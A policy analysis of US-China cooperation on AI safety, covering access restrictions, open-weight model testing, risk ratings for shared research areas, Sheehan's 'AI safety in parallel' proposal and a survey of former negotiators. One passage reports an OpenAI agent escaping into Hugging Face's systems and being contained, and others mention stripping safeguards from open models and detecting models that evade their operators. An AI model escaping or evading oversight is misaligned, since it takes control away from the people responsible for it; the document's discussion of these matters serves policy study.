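In June 2026, a suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic models added a barrier based on citizenship. Such a rule would affect a Chinese safety researcher at an American university as well as a commercial rival in Beijing.

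Accusations of distillation, such as those Anthropic has made against three Chinese developers, give American companies another reason to limit access. An independent safety tester can look much like a distiller to a company, because both send many prompts and save the replies. Blocking suspicious Chinese accounts in bulk would probably shut out some testers too.

China has also proposed export controls, which would cover AI tools trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking, according to Gulf News. Concordia AI concluded in October 2026 that the controls would not end the release of open-weight models. They might keep a powerful hacking model away from criminals abroad, as Bessent and Mallaby would want, but they would also keep American testers from examining the Chinese models that worry them most.

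Xiao Qian wrote in September that the obstacles to official cooperation were more political than technical, and advised against new sanctions or technology restrictions before the talks. Washington issued its rule on rented chips in November anyway, and the Shenzhen summit still went ahead. China Focus argues that research cooperation has intensified during the second Trump administration because private foundations sustain it. Climate cooperation, by contrast, shrank when presidents withdrew their support. The continuing meetings and joint papers support China Focus's view. But losing access to a model or dropping a joint project is less visible than cancelling a summit, so a list of meetings probably overstates how healthy the contact is.

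### What open-weight models still reveal

American researchers can study a Chinese open-weight model without Chinese cooperation. They can download it, run tests they would never share with China, and remove its safeguards to see what it can do without them. Chinese researchers can do the same. For example, Concordia AI's monitoring platform has tested whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous biological requests.

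Open models can also help in an emergency. Xiao cites reports that an open-source model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI helped contain the OpenAI agent that escaped into Hugging Face's systems. If the reports are right, the defenders could use the Chinese model without waiting for anyone in Beijing to approve it.

A model's weights do not show what data its developer used, how much compute the training took, or what stronger models the company has kept private. A test can also miss abilities that a better prompt would bring out. Access is unequal, because Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their models while the leading American developers keep their best ones closed. Chinese testers have to rely more on what American companies publish about their models, or on paid access that the companies can withdraw.

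Chinese developers may be growing more cautious too. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. Staged releases are a sensible precaution, but they would probably make foreign testers wait longer for the strongest models.

### Which safety knowledge is safe to share

Governments have shared safety technology with rivals before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

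AI safety research is hard to separate from AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer, makes models both better behaved and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues therefore rated four areas of joint work by how much each could advance AI capabilities globally, help a rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give a partner opportunities for sabotage.

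| Area of joint work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluation of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

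Protocols score best because they mostly record what both sides already know. One example is a shared definition of an AI incident, which the planned incident channel needs. There is still some risk that a government will use the process to promote standards that favour its own companies.

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification as a promising area for cooperation because methods for confirming claims, such as how much compute a training run used, do not make models more capable. The main danger is that one partner could later use a hidden flaw to fake compliance, so they suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The subject has probably become more sensitive than their April 2025 rating suggests. In July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about tracking features, and a Chinese engineer who helped design a chip monitor might now have to justify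 that work in China.

Sharing evaluations carries more risk because a good test for a dangerous ability also shows how to bring that ability out. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and developers then built the instruction into some of their systems. Sharing a similar technique for hacking tasks would also show others how to make models better at hacking. But two laboratories can share the software that runs and scores tests without sharing the questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has published such a program, called Inspect.

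These ratings are judgments, and Bucknall and colleagues did not assess the benefits of each area. The safest topics for cooperation may do the least to prevent a disaster. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy raises a similar concern in its brief *Topics for Track IIs*, that unofficial talks could spread knowledge of how to build offensive systems or reveal what a country's AI can do.

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest a different forum for each subject, based on the overlap they found between the two countries' documents:

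- Governments would discuss tests for dangerous abilities and ways to keep advanced models from non-state actors.
- Standards bodies would handle reliability and resistance to attack in commercial products.
- Industry groups would work on labelling AI-generated content.
- Track II talks would take up newer ideas, such as registering models above a compute threshold or using AI to test other AI systems.

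This division keeps the most sensitive subject out of unofficial talks but leaves it to the official dialogue, whose known participants are trade negotiators with little technical staff. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that the topics with the most overlap may not be the most valuable to discuss. About 86 percent of the American passages they coded came from executive branch documents or laws, above all Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked.

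### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" proposes that each country reduce the dangers of its own models, whatever the other does, because this protects its own people. The two would not need a joint research programme, but they would tell each other about new threats and good ways to detect and prevent them, through the official dialogue for sensitive matters and Track II talks for the rest. He rejects loosening chip controls in return for this exchange.

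Sheehan suggests judging a technique by comparing how much safer it makes a model with how much more capable. If it would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he thinks the United States should want even an adversary to use it. These figures are illustrative, and there is no agreed scale for measuring either gain, but the principle still helps in clear cases. A method for detecting when a model is trying to evade its operators would probably qualify, while a set of prompts that draws out a model's best work on pathogens probably would not. If officials think a technical exchange is too risky, Sheehan suggests they discuss their general approach to testing instead.

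China would contribute to the exchange as well as benefit from it. Sheehan points to its experience of regulating AI, including compulsory registration and testing of models, labels on AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and new safeguards for AI agents. American officials could study how the system works without copying its political censorship.

Sheehan wants the talks to give each government confidence that the other understands a danger and knows how to reduce it, though he does not expect the two to trust each other. If Chinese officials say they test for a certain risk, American specialists can ask which tests they use and what happened when a model failed. Vague answers would suggest that the officials don't understand the risk or how to reduce it. Good answers would be less conclusive because, as Sheehan acknowledges, a government can understand a risk and still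 decide to take it.

Sheehan also argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume the worst and race. In one model of an AI race, however, rivals who learn they are nearly level take fewer precautions. But that result concerns knowledge of capabilities, while Sheehan's proposal mainly covers safeguards. A government that learned how its rival tests models, but not how capable those models are, would get much of the reassurance with little of the incentive to take fewer precautions.

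### How former negotiators rate the topics

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel polled the seven former US officials and six people from AI safety or Track II work. The officials had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Each person rated the twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress, and for value, meaning the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

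The former officials and the Track II group broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics would be valuable, but they differed on whether it would work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent feasibility, while the Track II group was more hopeful and also considered the topics more urgent. Kimmel then combined feasibility and value to identify four leading topics, only one of which was among the officials' two.

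| Topic | Above 50 percent feasibility for former officials | Among the leaders on feasibility and value combined |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | Yes | Yes |
| Using new models to fix flaws in open-source software | Yes | No |
| AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | No | Yes |
| Biosecurity controls on models | No | Yes |
| Dangers from non-state actors | No | Yes |

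Three of the four leading topics scored well overall, even though former negotiators thought their chances were even at best. Kimmel recommends starting with weapons risks, because specialists can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align. Xiao Qian and the Asia Society also favour starting with misuse, so the advice comes from both countries. The former officials thought fixing open-source software was feasible, but Kimmel warns that it would need close cooperation, not just a statement of principles.

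The survey is so small that one person could change the ranking. If one of the seven officials had given a topic a 4 instead of a 2, its average would have risen by about 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Both groups came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, so neither is a representative sample. He does not explain how he converted the ratings to percentages. He took some topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, whose documents date from 2024 or earlier, and others from news coverage of the May announcement.

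All seven negotiators were American, so their ratings reflect what they saw Chinese officials accept or refuse. Former Chinese officials might rank the topics differently, perhaps with more doubt about whether Washington would keep its word. The gap between the two groups is also hard to interpret. The negotiators may have become too pessimistic after years of failed talks, or the people who attend friendly expert meetings may underestimate what happens when a government has to commit itself.
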